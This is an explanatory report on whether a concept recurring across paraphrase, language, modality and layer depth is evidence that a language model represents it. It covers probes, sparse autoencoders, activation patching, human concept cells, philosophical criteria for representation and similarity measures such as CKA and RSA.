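# Concept recurrence across paraphrase, modality and layer depth as evidence of internal representation in language models

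## The question and the parts of a language model it concerns

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. Concept recurrence means that the same internal state reappears in the model when the same concept appears in a different surface form (another wording, language, notation or medium) or at a different depth in the model's computation. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, use recurrence as evidence that a model has an internal representation of a concept. The strength of that evidence depends a good deal on what they compare and how they measure it.

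Suppose someone asks a model for the opposite of "small" in English, then in French, where the word is "petit", and then in Chinese, where it is "小". A competent model gets all three right, but it could do so in two ways. Training may have produced three separate associations, one per language, each linking a familiar string of words to the word that usually follows. Or all three requests may produce the same internal states for smallness and oppositeness, while another part of the model determines the language of the answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the two possibilities as a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" running in parallel, or a core that the languages share. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the antonym question to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models.

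For the model to hold one concept here, some part of its internal state must be common to the three requests. Other parts must differ, since a model that answers in French has to keep the information that the request was in French. The common part should be missing when the phrasing stays the same and the subject changes, say to the opposite of "hot". Later computation should also depend on that part in the same way whichever language produced it. To test this, a researcher needs to know what a "state" is and what could count as a part of one.

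### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, which is how the last position in a request can hold information about a word near the start. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately using many simple units called neurons. An activation is the vector the model computes at one token and one layer.

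Neither part of a layer overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the accumulating total the residual stream. At a given token position, after layer $\ell$, it is

$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell}\left(a^{(j)} + m^{(j)}\right),$$

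where $x^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector and $a^{(j)}$ and $m^{(j)}$ are what attention and the MLP add at layer $j$. Every later layer takes its input from this running sum. Whatever a layer adds stays there until another layer adds something that cancels it.

Because the residual stream is additive, one could rotate it, and rotate every matrix that connects to it to match, without changing the model's behavior. A single coordinate, such as the 317th number in the vector, therefore has no meaning of its own, because the rotation would change it. Anything in the residual stream that carries a concept has to be describable without reference to particular coordinates, and a direction is the simplest such thing.

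### Why a concept may be a direction

Each neuron inside the MLP, by contrast, passes its value through a non-linear function, which does make the individual neuron special. But neurons that stand for a single concept seem to be rare in large language models. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

The linear representation hypothesis offers an alternative: a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, usually one spread over many neurons. The idea goes back to word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, give the form that most current work assumes:

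$$x = b + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, $f_i \geq 0$ is how strongly the concept is present, and $b$ is a constant. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, illustrate the formula with the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". Its vector would contain a term for tennis, one for each player, and others for a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory. Nearly all other coefficients would be zero. In the antonym case, there would be a direction for smallness, and recurrence would mean that its coefficient is high at "small", "petit" and "小".

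A residual stream has between hundreds and tens of thousands of dimensions, and a space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. A model that writes about everything presumably needs many more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied how a network can fit in more concepts by using directions that are only almost at right angles, which it calls superposition. A high-dimensional space has a vast number of such directions, but using them causes interference, meaning that the presence of one concept looks like the faint presence of others. The network can tolerate this when concepts are sparse, so that few of them occur in any one input. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that if at most $k$ of $m$ concepts are present at once, a number of dimensions on the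 order of $k^2 \log m$ is enough to store all $m$ and read each one back linearly. For a fixed $k$, the number of concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The linear representation hypothesis is useful but imprecise. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, on which every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, on which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is close to unfalsifiable, because a defender can always reply that the failed case was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify the model, the location in the model, the concept and the dataset for each claim. On that view, "the model represents smallness as a direction"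 is shorthand for a claim about one model at one layer on one collection of texts.

### The linear probe

If the researcher already knows which concept to look for, the standard instrument is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced it for image networks. The researcher collects inputs and labels each one for the property, for instance whether a text is about something small. The model processes the inputs, and the researcher stores its activations $h$ at one layer. The probe then computes

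$$\operatorname{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

which is a probability for each label, and training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. The model itself does not change; Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points. To test for recurrence, one trains the probe on activations from one surface form and tries it on another, such as English and then French.

Accuracy is the share of unseen activations that the probe labels correctly. It measures how well a flat boundary separates the classes at that layer, and therefore how accessible the information is. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same image file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could not recognize the lion from it quickly enough to react. Likewise, when a probe does better at a later layer, the earlier layers have put existing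 information about the input into a more usable form without adding to it.

A high score can mislead, because a probe with enough freedom may learn the task itself. Even random processing helps it: in an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio's probe error fell from 8% to 2% with no learning in the network at all. The usual check, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out, is a control task. The researcher gives the inputs random labels, trains the same kind of probe on those, and subtracts:

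$$\text{selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{target}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control}}.$$

A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones shows very little about the representation. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), low accuracy is weak evidence that a property is absent, because it shows only that a linear classifier could not recover the property where the probe was applied.

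A trained probe also does not reveal the direction along which the model stores the concept. Write $a_j$ for the direction that stores concept $j$, $b_i$ for the probe for concept $i$, and $z_j$ for how strongly concept $j$ is present. The probe's reading is then

$$\hat{z}_i = \sum_j z_j \langle b_i, a_j \rangle.$$

For the reading to be correct, $b_i$ must give about 1 on its own concept's direction and about 0 on all the others. Garg and colleagues draw a case where the directions for "cat" and "happy" are not at right angles, but two probes still recover both concepts perfectly because the cat probe is at right angles to the happy direction and the happy probe is at right angles to the cat direction. Neither probe points the same way as the direction it reads. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probes and stored directions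 are different kinds of mathematical object, which respond differently to a change of coordinates. Finding similar probe weights in English and French is therefore not quite the same as finding similar stored directions.

### The sparse autoencoder

A probe finds only what someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained without labels to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of Bolik and colleagues, it has an encoder and a decoder:

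$$z = \tau\left(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d.$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a longer list $z$, whose entries are called latents. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own direction, a column of $W_d$, and adds the results to rebuild $x$. Training makes the rebuilt $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), $z$ can be from two to over a hundred times as long as $x$. Because $z$ is so much longer, copying $x$ would be easy if all the latents could be active at once. The rule $\tau$ prevents this by keeping most of them at zero.

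Three rules are common:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero. On its own this does not force many zeros, so the training objective usually includes a penalty on the total size of the latents.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and discards the rest.
- JumpReLU has a learned threshold for each latent. Values below it become zero and values above it pass through unchanged.

The choice affects any later comparison of active latents. TopK fixes the number of active latents, so a new latent can become active only if another becomes inactive, as Bolik and colleagues note. Adding the word "yellow" before "shovel" may then deactivate a latent connected with shovels even if the model still represents the shovel.

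A latent is not the same as a concept. SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts, without reference to meaning. A person or another model later proposes a description of each latent after reading the texts on which it is active. A latent labeled "smallness" might respond only to the English word, or it might be one of several that divide the concept between them. Peng and colleagues point out that two SAEs trained on the same model learn different dictionaries when only their random starting values differ. Bolik and colleagues use "feature" for a concept the model really operates on and "latent" for what the SAE has learned, but many papers use "feature" for both, which hides some of the difference. A report of a shared feature is usually a measurement of a shared latent.

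*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the output of the model's MLPs instead of reconstructing its own input. Each latent takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one, which lets researchers trace how one latent influences another.

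### Activation patching

Neither probes nor SAEs show whether the model uses what they find. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, which a probe can establish, from its use in producing the output, which takes an intervention to establish. The intervention most relevant to recurrence is activation patching, in which the researcher replaces all or part of an activation with one recorded on another input and observes how the output changes. For example, one could record the state at "hot" in an English request for an antonym and insert it at "petit" in a French one. If the model now answers with the French word for "cold", the English state can replace the French one in this task. Replacing the whole vector is crude because it also transfers everything else the state carries from the English request, including its language. A finer version rotates both vectors with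 a matrix $R$, replaces only a chosen set of coordinates in the French vector $h_{\text{base}}$ with those of the English vector $h_{\text{source}}$, and rotates the result back: $h_{\text{new}} = R^{\top}[(I - \Pi)Rh_{\text{base}} + \Pi R h_{\text{source}}]$, where $\Pi$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero.

### Wording, medium and depth

Tests of recurrence vary one of three things, and each kind of variation removes a different rival explanation.

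Paraphrasing or translating a text tests whether an internal state is tied to particular tokens. A state that appears at both "small" and the French "petit" cannot be a record of the English spelling. It could still reflect the general topic or the contexts in which the words usually occur, since words used in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors whether or not the model has anything worth calling a concept.

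Changing the medium or notation is a stronger test than paraphrasing. A photograph, a line of code and an equation share few words and little grammar with an English sentence, so word habits are a much weaker explanation for a concept that recurs across them. The test still needs care, because photographs can contain printed words and programs contain many English variable names.

A state that recurs at many layers is unlikely to be a quirk of one layer or of an instrument fitted there. But the residual stream is a running sum, so the starting vector for the token "small" remains part of it unless some layer cancels it, and a trace of the word could appear at every layer. Recurrence across layers is therefore evidence about meaning only when the wording or modality has also changed.

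## Why recurrence might be evidence that a model represents a concept

That a state survives a change of wording or medium is an observation about activations. Concluding from it that the model represents a concept takes an argument, which researchers mostly leave implicit. Written out, it goes like this:

1. The inputs share a content.
2. The inputs share little else.
3. An internal state returns on all of these inputs and does not appear on controls, which are inputs that lack the content.
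4. The best explanation is that the state carries the content.

The conclusion is only as good as the list of rival explanations someone has considered. Let $E$ be the observed recurrence, $C$ the hypothesis that the state carries the content, and $R$ a rival. The evidence changes the odds between them as follows:

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid R)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(R)}.$$

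If hypothesis $R$ predicts the recurrence as strongly as hypothesis $C$ does, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Testing more paraphrases will not help if $R$ and $C$ predict the same result for each one. The researcher needs an input for which the two hypotheses predict different results.

When rival explanations fail, a good reason to prefer the representational one is that it can cover many cases at once. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Yetman uses Nicholas Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. If the squirrel represents its goal and the space around it, one explanation covers every case, whereas a basic neurobiological explanation would differ from case to case. Likewise, a single state for smallness would explain a model's correct answers in three languages, which would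 otherwise each need a separate explanation.

### Rival explanations

Researchers judge whether inputs have the same content, and their judgments are often only roughly correct. French "petit" means "small", but "petit ami" means "boyfriend". A photograph of a bridge also shows water and weather. Inputs that share one concept also nearly always share others, which is a harder problem. For example, three texts about the Golden Gate Bridge are also about San Francisco.

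Shared tokens are the easiest rival explanation to understand. Translation replaces most words but tends to leave names and numerals unchanged, and related languages share many word fragments. Yetman describes a hypothetical English-French translator that sorts words by their pairs of letters. It has never encountered "kitty", but "kitty" shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so the translator correctly gives "chaton". An internal state for that group of words would recur for both words. Yetman still counts such a state as a representation, but of letter pairs. The word "kitchen" would be a good control, since it shares several letter pairs with "kitten" but is unrelated to cats.

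Topic is harder to rule out as the explanation for recurrence. "Djokovic beat Nadal" and "Nadal beat Djokovic" have the same words and topic but disagree about who won. A state that recurs on both may carry information about tennis or the players, but it does not distinguish the two results. If the only controls are recipes, the experiment cannot show whether a state tracks the topic or the specific claim, because recipes differ from the tennis sentences in both.

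Position and length matter because researchers usually read the activation at the last token or average it over all tokens. Paraphrases of a short sentence tend to be short. If the controls are long passages, a state that depends only on length will recur across all the paraphrases and none of the controls. Researchers can rule out this explanation fairly easily by matching the controls for length and reading them at comparable positions.

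The measurement method can also make a concept appear to recur when the model has no shared representation of it. Suppose a model stores smallness along one direction in English and along another, at right angles to it, in French. A linear probe trained on both languages together can succeed by adding the two directions, and its score will look like evidence of a shared state. Training on English alone and testing on French avoids this. An SAE latent that is active on almost every input will also be active on almost every paraphrase, which is one reason to look at controls. Overlap can also occur by chance. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations grows as models get larger.

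### Concept cells

The argument is older than language models. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues applied it to recordings from eight epilepsy patients in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). Doctors had implanted electrodes in the patients to find where their seizures began. The electrodes recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. In a first session, each patient looked at about 94 pictures of celebrities, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers then showed three to eight different versions of each celebrity, building, animal or object that had produced a response.

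The researchers recorded 993 units, each a single neuron or a small group of neurons that the electrode could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those 132 responded to 2.8% of the pictures on average. One neuron fired at all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, and hardly or not at all at the other 80 images. Another fired at photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the letters "Halle Berry". It did not respond this way to images of Catwoman that were not Berry.

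To measure this, the researchers computed how well a unit's firing separated the pictures of one person from all the other pictures, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They repeated the calculation for 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. A unit counted as invariant only if its score for the person was higher than all 99 random scores. By this test, 51 of the 132 units were invariant.

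The response to the written name made the result persuasive, because a row of letters looks nothing like a face. The response to the seven photographs could have come from some visual feature they share, although the researchers had varied clothing, size and viewpoint to make that unlikely. Later experiments added speech. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a neuron that fired in response to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name.

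Such abstract responses were uncommon in 2005, when only eight of the 132 units responded selectively to both a person and that person's name. The share was higher in the newer recordings in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, where 86 of the 314 neurons that responded to exactly one picture also responded to the matching written name. The two shares have different denominators, so comparing them does not cleanly measure change.

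Researchers disagree more about what the neurons respond to. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston neuron also fired at a picture of Lisa Kudrow, who acted with her in *Friends*, and the Winfrey neuron fired weakly at Whoopi Goldberg. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) show a neuron that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in *Rocky* films. They interpret this as an association that the patient learned from experience. Other researchers have proposed that some of these neurons respond to visual similarity between faces. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that those researchers showed each picture only once, used a weak threshold for a response, and found responses that came too late to be part of visual perception. Quian Quiroga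 has a stake in this debate, but the objections are specific and others can check them.

Popular accounts revived the 1960s idea of a "grandmother cell", a single neuron that stands for a single familiar person. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had rejected that reading in the original paper. They had found pictures that activated these neurons in about half an hour, using a tiny sample of everything a person can recognize. This would have been very unlikely if each neuron responded to only one thing, so each probably responds to several. The dispute has continued, and a published commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science* argues that concept cells and grandmother cells are the same thing, since researchers define both by their response across different senses.

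### What it takes to represent something

In machine learning, "representation" often means any internal activation, and in that sense language models uncontroversially have representations. Philosophers of cognitive science require more. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to turn their requirements into tests for language models. Harding starts with a task, defined as a set of inputs and a measure of output quality, and proposes three criteria for when a model's activations represent a property.

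The first is information. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the activation, the information that $h$ carries about $Z$ is the reduction in uncertainty about $Z$ that comes from knowing $h$:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \geq H(Z) - L,$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty and $L$ is a probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy. A probe with a low error on unseen inputs therefore guarantees a minimum amount of information.

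To test Harding's second criterion, use, the researcher removes the information about $Z$ from an activation, disturbing information about other properties as little as possible, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural moves both probabilities to 50%, the model was using that information. If the model instead switches to "was", the intervention has damaged something else.

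The remaining criterion is misrepresentation, which requires that the state can be wrong. Harding imagines a model that judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the internal state to indicate a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes the same kind of error in a small network that compares pairs of inputs. The network represents two different inputs as the same and then outputs the wrong label.

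A state that recurs when a concept is present and not when it is absent carries information about that concept. But a model can carry this information without recurrence. In the earlier case, where smallness has one direction in English and another in French, a separate probe for each language could recover it perfectly. Recurrence would also show that the information has the same format in both languages.

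*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts concepts of representation into three levels. On the least demanding, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The second level, usability, requires information that is relevant to the system's goals or in a format that a later process could read. The third requires the state to actually influence what the system does. The review discusses invariance under usability, using the example of a state for "there is a cat" that is the same whether someone sees, feels or hears the cat. Later processes can then be simpler, because one way of reading the state works for all three senses.

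So recurrence is evidence of usability as well as information, but establishing use takes an intervention such as activation patching. A state could recur in every language and medium without any later layer using it. The concept-cell recordings have the same limit. The patients only had to press a key to indicate whether a picture contained a human face, which they could do without knowing whose face it was. By Harding's criteria, the experiment does not show that they used identity information for the task.

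This may seem odd, since the patients surely could have used it for something else. Yetman objects to the task-relative part of Harding's account for a similar reason. Someone with a map of Toronto can use it to get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre or between any other two points in the city, and having the map should explain all of these trips. Yetman therefore asks for information that the system can exploit, and for a state that helps cause robust behavior related to the feature in general. He offers these conditions as sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary. Recurrence fits this version better, because its appeal is that the same state might serve translation, summary and question answering. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, since a researcher could define Harding's task broadly enough to include all three.

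Yetman also leaves out misrepresentation. Harding includes it because correct representation should explain a system's success and incorrect representation its failure. Yetman replies that this depends on how the system uses the state. A driver who reads an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about everything else. This objection seems right against using error to test whether something is a representation at all, but error still matters for deciding what a state represents. In another of the 2005 recordings, one unit fired at pictures of the Sydney Opera House, at the words "Sydney Opera", and at pictures of the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House, so the unit may well have represented the Opera House and misrepresented the temple. The firing pattern alone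 is equally consistent with the unit not representing the Opera House, so the evidence for misrepresentation comes from the patient's answer.

### Recurrence as a standard for belief

A belief is a more demanding case than a concept such as smallness. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what an internal state would have to do to count as the model's tag for "this sentence is true". They propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

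- **Accuracy:** the tag is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** the tag is logically consistent, works on combinations of sentences, and stays the same when someone rephrases a sentence.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the tag works across subject areas.
- **Use:** the model tends to rely on the tag, in the way one would expect of a belief, when it determines its output.

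Coherence includes recurrence across paraphrases, so "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same tag. Uniformity is close to a requirement of recurrence across subjects. A probe for truth that works on the sizes of numbers should also work on the locations of cities. If the model stored truth along the same line for both subjects but in opposite directions, it would fail uniformity, because someone would need to know the subject before interpreting the model's internal state.

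Existing probes have done poorly by these standards. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that identified true statements with high accuracy, but their data contained sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein, in earlier work, tested such probes on sentences with "not". Accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark later found that the direction of truth seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity.

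They include uniformity as a pragmatic condition, partly because people can find a uniform representation and read it in new domains. They allow that a model could track truth with a different method for each kind of sentence and still, in some sense, have beliefs. Better instruments might also reveal a regularity that a single linear probe misses, so a failure to find recurrence, like low probe accuracy, is weak evidence that the model lacks the representation.

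A state that recurs may represent a different property that usually accompanies the intended concept. Burns and colleagues searched for a representation of truth without labels, by looking for coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that too many other properties are coherent in the same way, such as "most Westerners believe this" and "this is true and easy to verify". These properties nearly always coincide with truth on ordinary facts, so a state that represents one of them would recur on almost all the same sentences as a state that represents truth.

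### The bridge and the landmark

Suppose a researcher is looking for a model's representation of bridges, using English and French passages about bridges, photographs of bridges, and recipes and tax forms as controls. One state appears on every bridge input and on none of the controls, so the researcher labels it "bridge". But the bridges in the dataset are famous, because those are the ones people mostly write about and photograph, and the state actually tracks famous landmarks. For each concept the state might represent, the table lists the inputs on which it should appear.

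| Input | Bridge | Famous landmark | Famous bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text about the Golden Gate Bridge | yes | yes | yes |
| Photograph of the Brooklyn Bridge | yes | yes | yes |
| Recipe for soup | no | no | no |
| Text about a plank across a ditch | yes | no | no |
| Text about the Eiffel Tower | no | yes | no |

The original experiment consists of the first three rows, where all three columns match, and more languages would only add more rows of the same kind. The state does carry a meaning that all the bridge inputs share, but the researcher has chosen the wrong shared meaning as its label. This mistake doesn't depend on any of the rival explanations from earlier in the section, since it can happen even when the inputs share no tokens, the controls match in length and the instrument works perfectly. Testing the plank and the Eiffel Tower as well would allow the researcher to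 correct the label.

Better contrasts rule out some interpretations of a state but still leave more than one. Suppose the state also appears on a text about a casino's half-size copy of the Eiffel Tower. Either it represents famous landmarks and the model has made a mistake, or it represents "famous landmark or copy of one" and there is no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren illustrate it with a mental state that dogs normally cause but a horse sometimes causes in poor light. Correlation alone cannot show whether the state means "dog" and is sometimes wrong, or means "dog, or horse in poor light" and is always right. They conclude that measuring how similarly two models organize their inputs cannot show what either model represents, and the same reasoning applies to a state that recurs within one model.

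*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) separates this content determination problem from the question of how a system comes to have representations at all. Wu also distinguishes a statistical encoding, whose operations follow regularities in the data, from a state whose use depends on what it is about. Recurrence is compatible with both kinds of state, so the landmark state might be a statistical encoding that groups texts because similar words surround the Eiffel Tower and the Golden Gate Bridge.

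The usual response is to appeal to the state's function. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, and suppose that it responds identically to electrical outlets that look like faces. It would represent "face or outlet" if only the information it carries mattered, but if its function is to help identify other people, it represents faces and misrepresents the outlets. A language model has no evolutionary history to supply such a function, but Landau and Keren note that on Shea's theory learning can supply one. However, predicting the next token is such a general function that it gives little reason to prefer "famous landmark" to "famous bridge" as what a state represents.

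The state's effect on later layers is more informative. Making words about tickets and opening hours more likely would favor the landmark, while making words about rivers and tolls more likely would favor the bridge. Even this may not give a single answer. Neuroscientists have identified the brain states that support a frog's detection of prey, but Baker and colleagues point out that researchers still debate what those states represent.

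## How an activation signature is defined and compared

To test whether a model's state for smallness recurs when the text is in French, a researcher needs a rule for when two activations count as the same state. The rule combines an activation signature, the pattern that identifies a concept inside the model, with a measure of how similar two signatures are. Researchers can define both in many ways, and their choices can make the same two sentences look closely related or barely related.

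### Which tokens and which layer

A 20-word sentence produces at least 20 activations at every layer. Many studies use only the one at the last token. In most language models, attention can bring in information only from earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can depend on the whole text. But the model also uses that activation to predict what comes next, which after a full stop may have little to do with the concept.

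Reading the activation at the concept word, such as "shovel", avoids this problem but requires the text to contain such a word, and a paraphrase like "the tool for digging" has no single token for the concept. Averaging over all tokens works for any text, but if a concept affects one token in 20, its contribution is divided by 20. A third option is to take the union of the SAE latents active on each token. This includes the concept wherever it occurs, but longer passages have larger unions, so length alone changes the overlap.

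Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, compared several ways of reducing a sentence's token activations to one signature, using 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian and Google's Gemma 3 27B. Using the last token's activations cleanly separated related sentences from unrelated ones. Averaging over tokens gave erratic results from layer to layer, and taking the maximum over tokens pushed the overlaps between signatures close to 1. These results support using the last token for short, complete sentences, but they may not hold for long passages that mention the concept early.

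The two inputs normally have to be read at the same layer, at least with SAEs. Each SAE belongs to one layer, and its 317th latent has no particular connection to the 317th latent of the next layer's SAE. Researchers who don't know where a concept should appear often compare the inputs at every layer and report the best result. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show how this inflates scores when someone compares every layer of one model with every layer of another. If the two models have nothing in common, the highest of $M$ scores still tends to be above the average. Its expected value is at most

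$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $\mu$ is the average score by chance, $\sigma$ describes how much the scores vary and $C$ is a constant. In simulations with random data, the highest score was larger for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Their solution is to shuffle the inputs so that they no longer match, repeat the whole search many times, and compare the real maximum with the maxima from the shuffled searches. A search over the layers of one model needs the same correction.

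### Vectors, directions and subspaces

The simplest signature is the whole activation vector, and the usual way to compare two vectors $x$ and $y$ is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two activation vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It ignores length, so a strong activation and a weak one can have a similarity of 1. It is also affected by whatever all activations have in common. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), where the 10 is a constant that appears on every input, have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although the parts that depend on the input are at right angles. Subtracting the average activation over many inputs removes the 10 and brings the similarity down to 0.

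A researcher who has a direction $d$ for the concept, perhaps from an SAE's decoder, can measure only the part of the activation $x$ along it, $d \cdot x$. This discards everything at right angles to $d$, such as the topic and the language, but the result depends on how well $d$ represents the concept. Some concepts need more than one direction, such as the days of the week, which models arrange in a circle. The signature is then a low-dimensional subspace, and a natural measure is the share of the activation's squared length that lies within it, $\lVert Px\rVert^2 / \lVert x\rVert^2$, where $P$ projects onto the subspace. A $k$-dimensional subspace captures $k/n$ of a random $n$-dimensional vector's squared length on average, so ten dimensions out of 4,096 would capture about 0.2%. This measure ignores where the activation lies inside the subspace, so Monday and Thursday could score the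 same.

### Sets of active latents

With an SAE, the signature is often the set of latents that are active on the input. For two sets $A$ and $B$, the Jaccard overlap is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of latents active in both inputs divided by the number active in either. It ignores how strongly each latent is active. It also depends entirely on the dictionary's indices. If an SAE has one latent for "small" and another for "petit", the two count as completely different, even if their directions are nearly the same. For the same reason, the overlap between sets from two different SAEs is meaningless unless someone has first matched their latents.

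Jaccard overlap falls both when new latents activate and when old ones stop activating, and these changes may matter in different ways. Suppose a text activates 50 latents, and a longer version activates the same 50 plus 50 new ones. The overlap is 0.5. If the second text instead activates 50 latents, 33 of them shared with the first, the overlap is 0.49, but about a third of the original latents are no longer active. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore reports the overlap along with the share of the new set that was not active before and the share of the old set that is no longer active. In its experiments, changing a prompt's context or wrapper altered the set of active latents more than small local edits did.

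The researcher also has to decide when a latent counts as active. The common rule is to count any value above zero, but its effect depends on the type of SAE. In a ReLU SAE, even a value of 0.001 counts as active, while a JumpReLU SAE sets values below each latent's learned threshold to zero. At layer 31 of Karne's model, the typical active latent was at 1.67 times its threshold, and only 11.6% of active latents were within 10% of it. Most of these latents would stay active if the thresholds were slightly higher, though those near the boundary could appear or disappear with small changes in wording.

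### Comparing whole geometries

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) compare how a whole collection of inputs is arranged. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks. Let each row of $X$ be the activation for an English sentence and the same row of $Y$ the activation for its French translation, after subtracting the average of each column. Linear CKA is then

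$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high if pairs of sentences that are similar in English are also similar in French. It does not change if someone rotates all the French activations together or multiplies them all by the same number.

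For Kornblith and colleagues this is an advantage, because two networks trained from different starting values may learn the same arrangement in different orientations. For recurrence within one model it is a serious limitation. Suppose a model had only two dimensions and stored four concepts like this:

| Concept | English activation | French activation |
|---|---|---|
| small | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
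| hot | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| big | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| cold | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

The French arrangement is the English one rotated by 90 degrees, so CKA is exactly 1. But each French word's activation is at right angles to that of its English translation, and the activation for "petit" is identical to the one for the English word "hot". No concept recurs here in the sense relevant to this report, and a later layer that used the English direction for smallness would get the French words wrong.

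RSA starts by measuring how different every pair of inputs is, for instance as 1 minus their cosine similarity. This gives a table of differences $D_X$ for English and another, $D_Y$, for French. The score is the rank correlation between the two:

$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \rho_S\left(\text{vec}(D_X),\,\text{vec}(D_Y)\right).$$

Here $\text{vec}$ lists the entries above the diagonal, so that each pair appears once, and $\rho_S$ is Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order of those entries. RSA is also unaffected by rotation and by changes in the sizes of the differences that preserve their order. It would also be 1 for the table above.

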